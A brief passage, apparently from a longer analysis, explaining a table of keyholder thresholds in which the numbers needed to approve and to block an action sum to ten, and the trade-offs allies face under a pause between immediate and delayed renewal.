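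In every column, the number of keyholders needed to approve an action and the number needed to block it add up to ten, so lowering one raises the other. Under the pause, an immediate renewal takes seven keyholders to approve and three to block, while a delayed one takes six to approve and four to block. Better custodians, refreshed shares and independent equipment would lower most of the percentages in the table, but the allies would still have to choose between those pairs of numbers.
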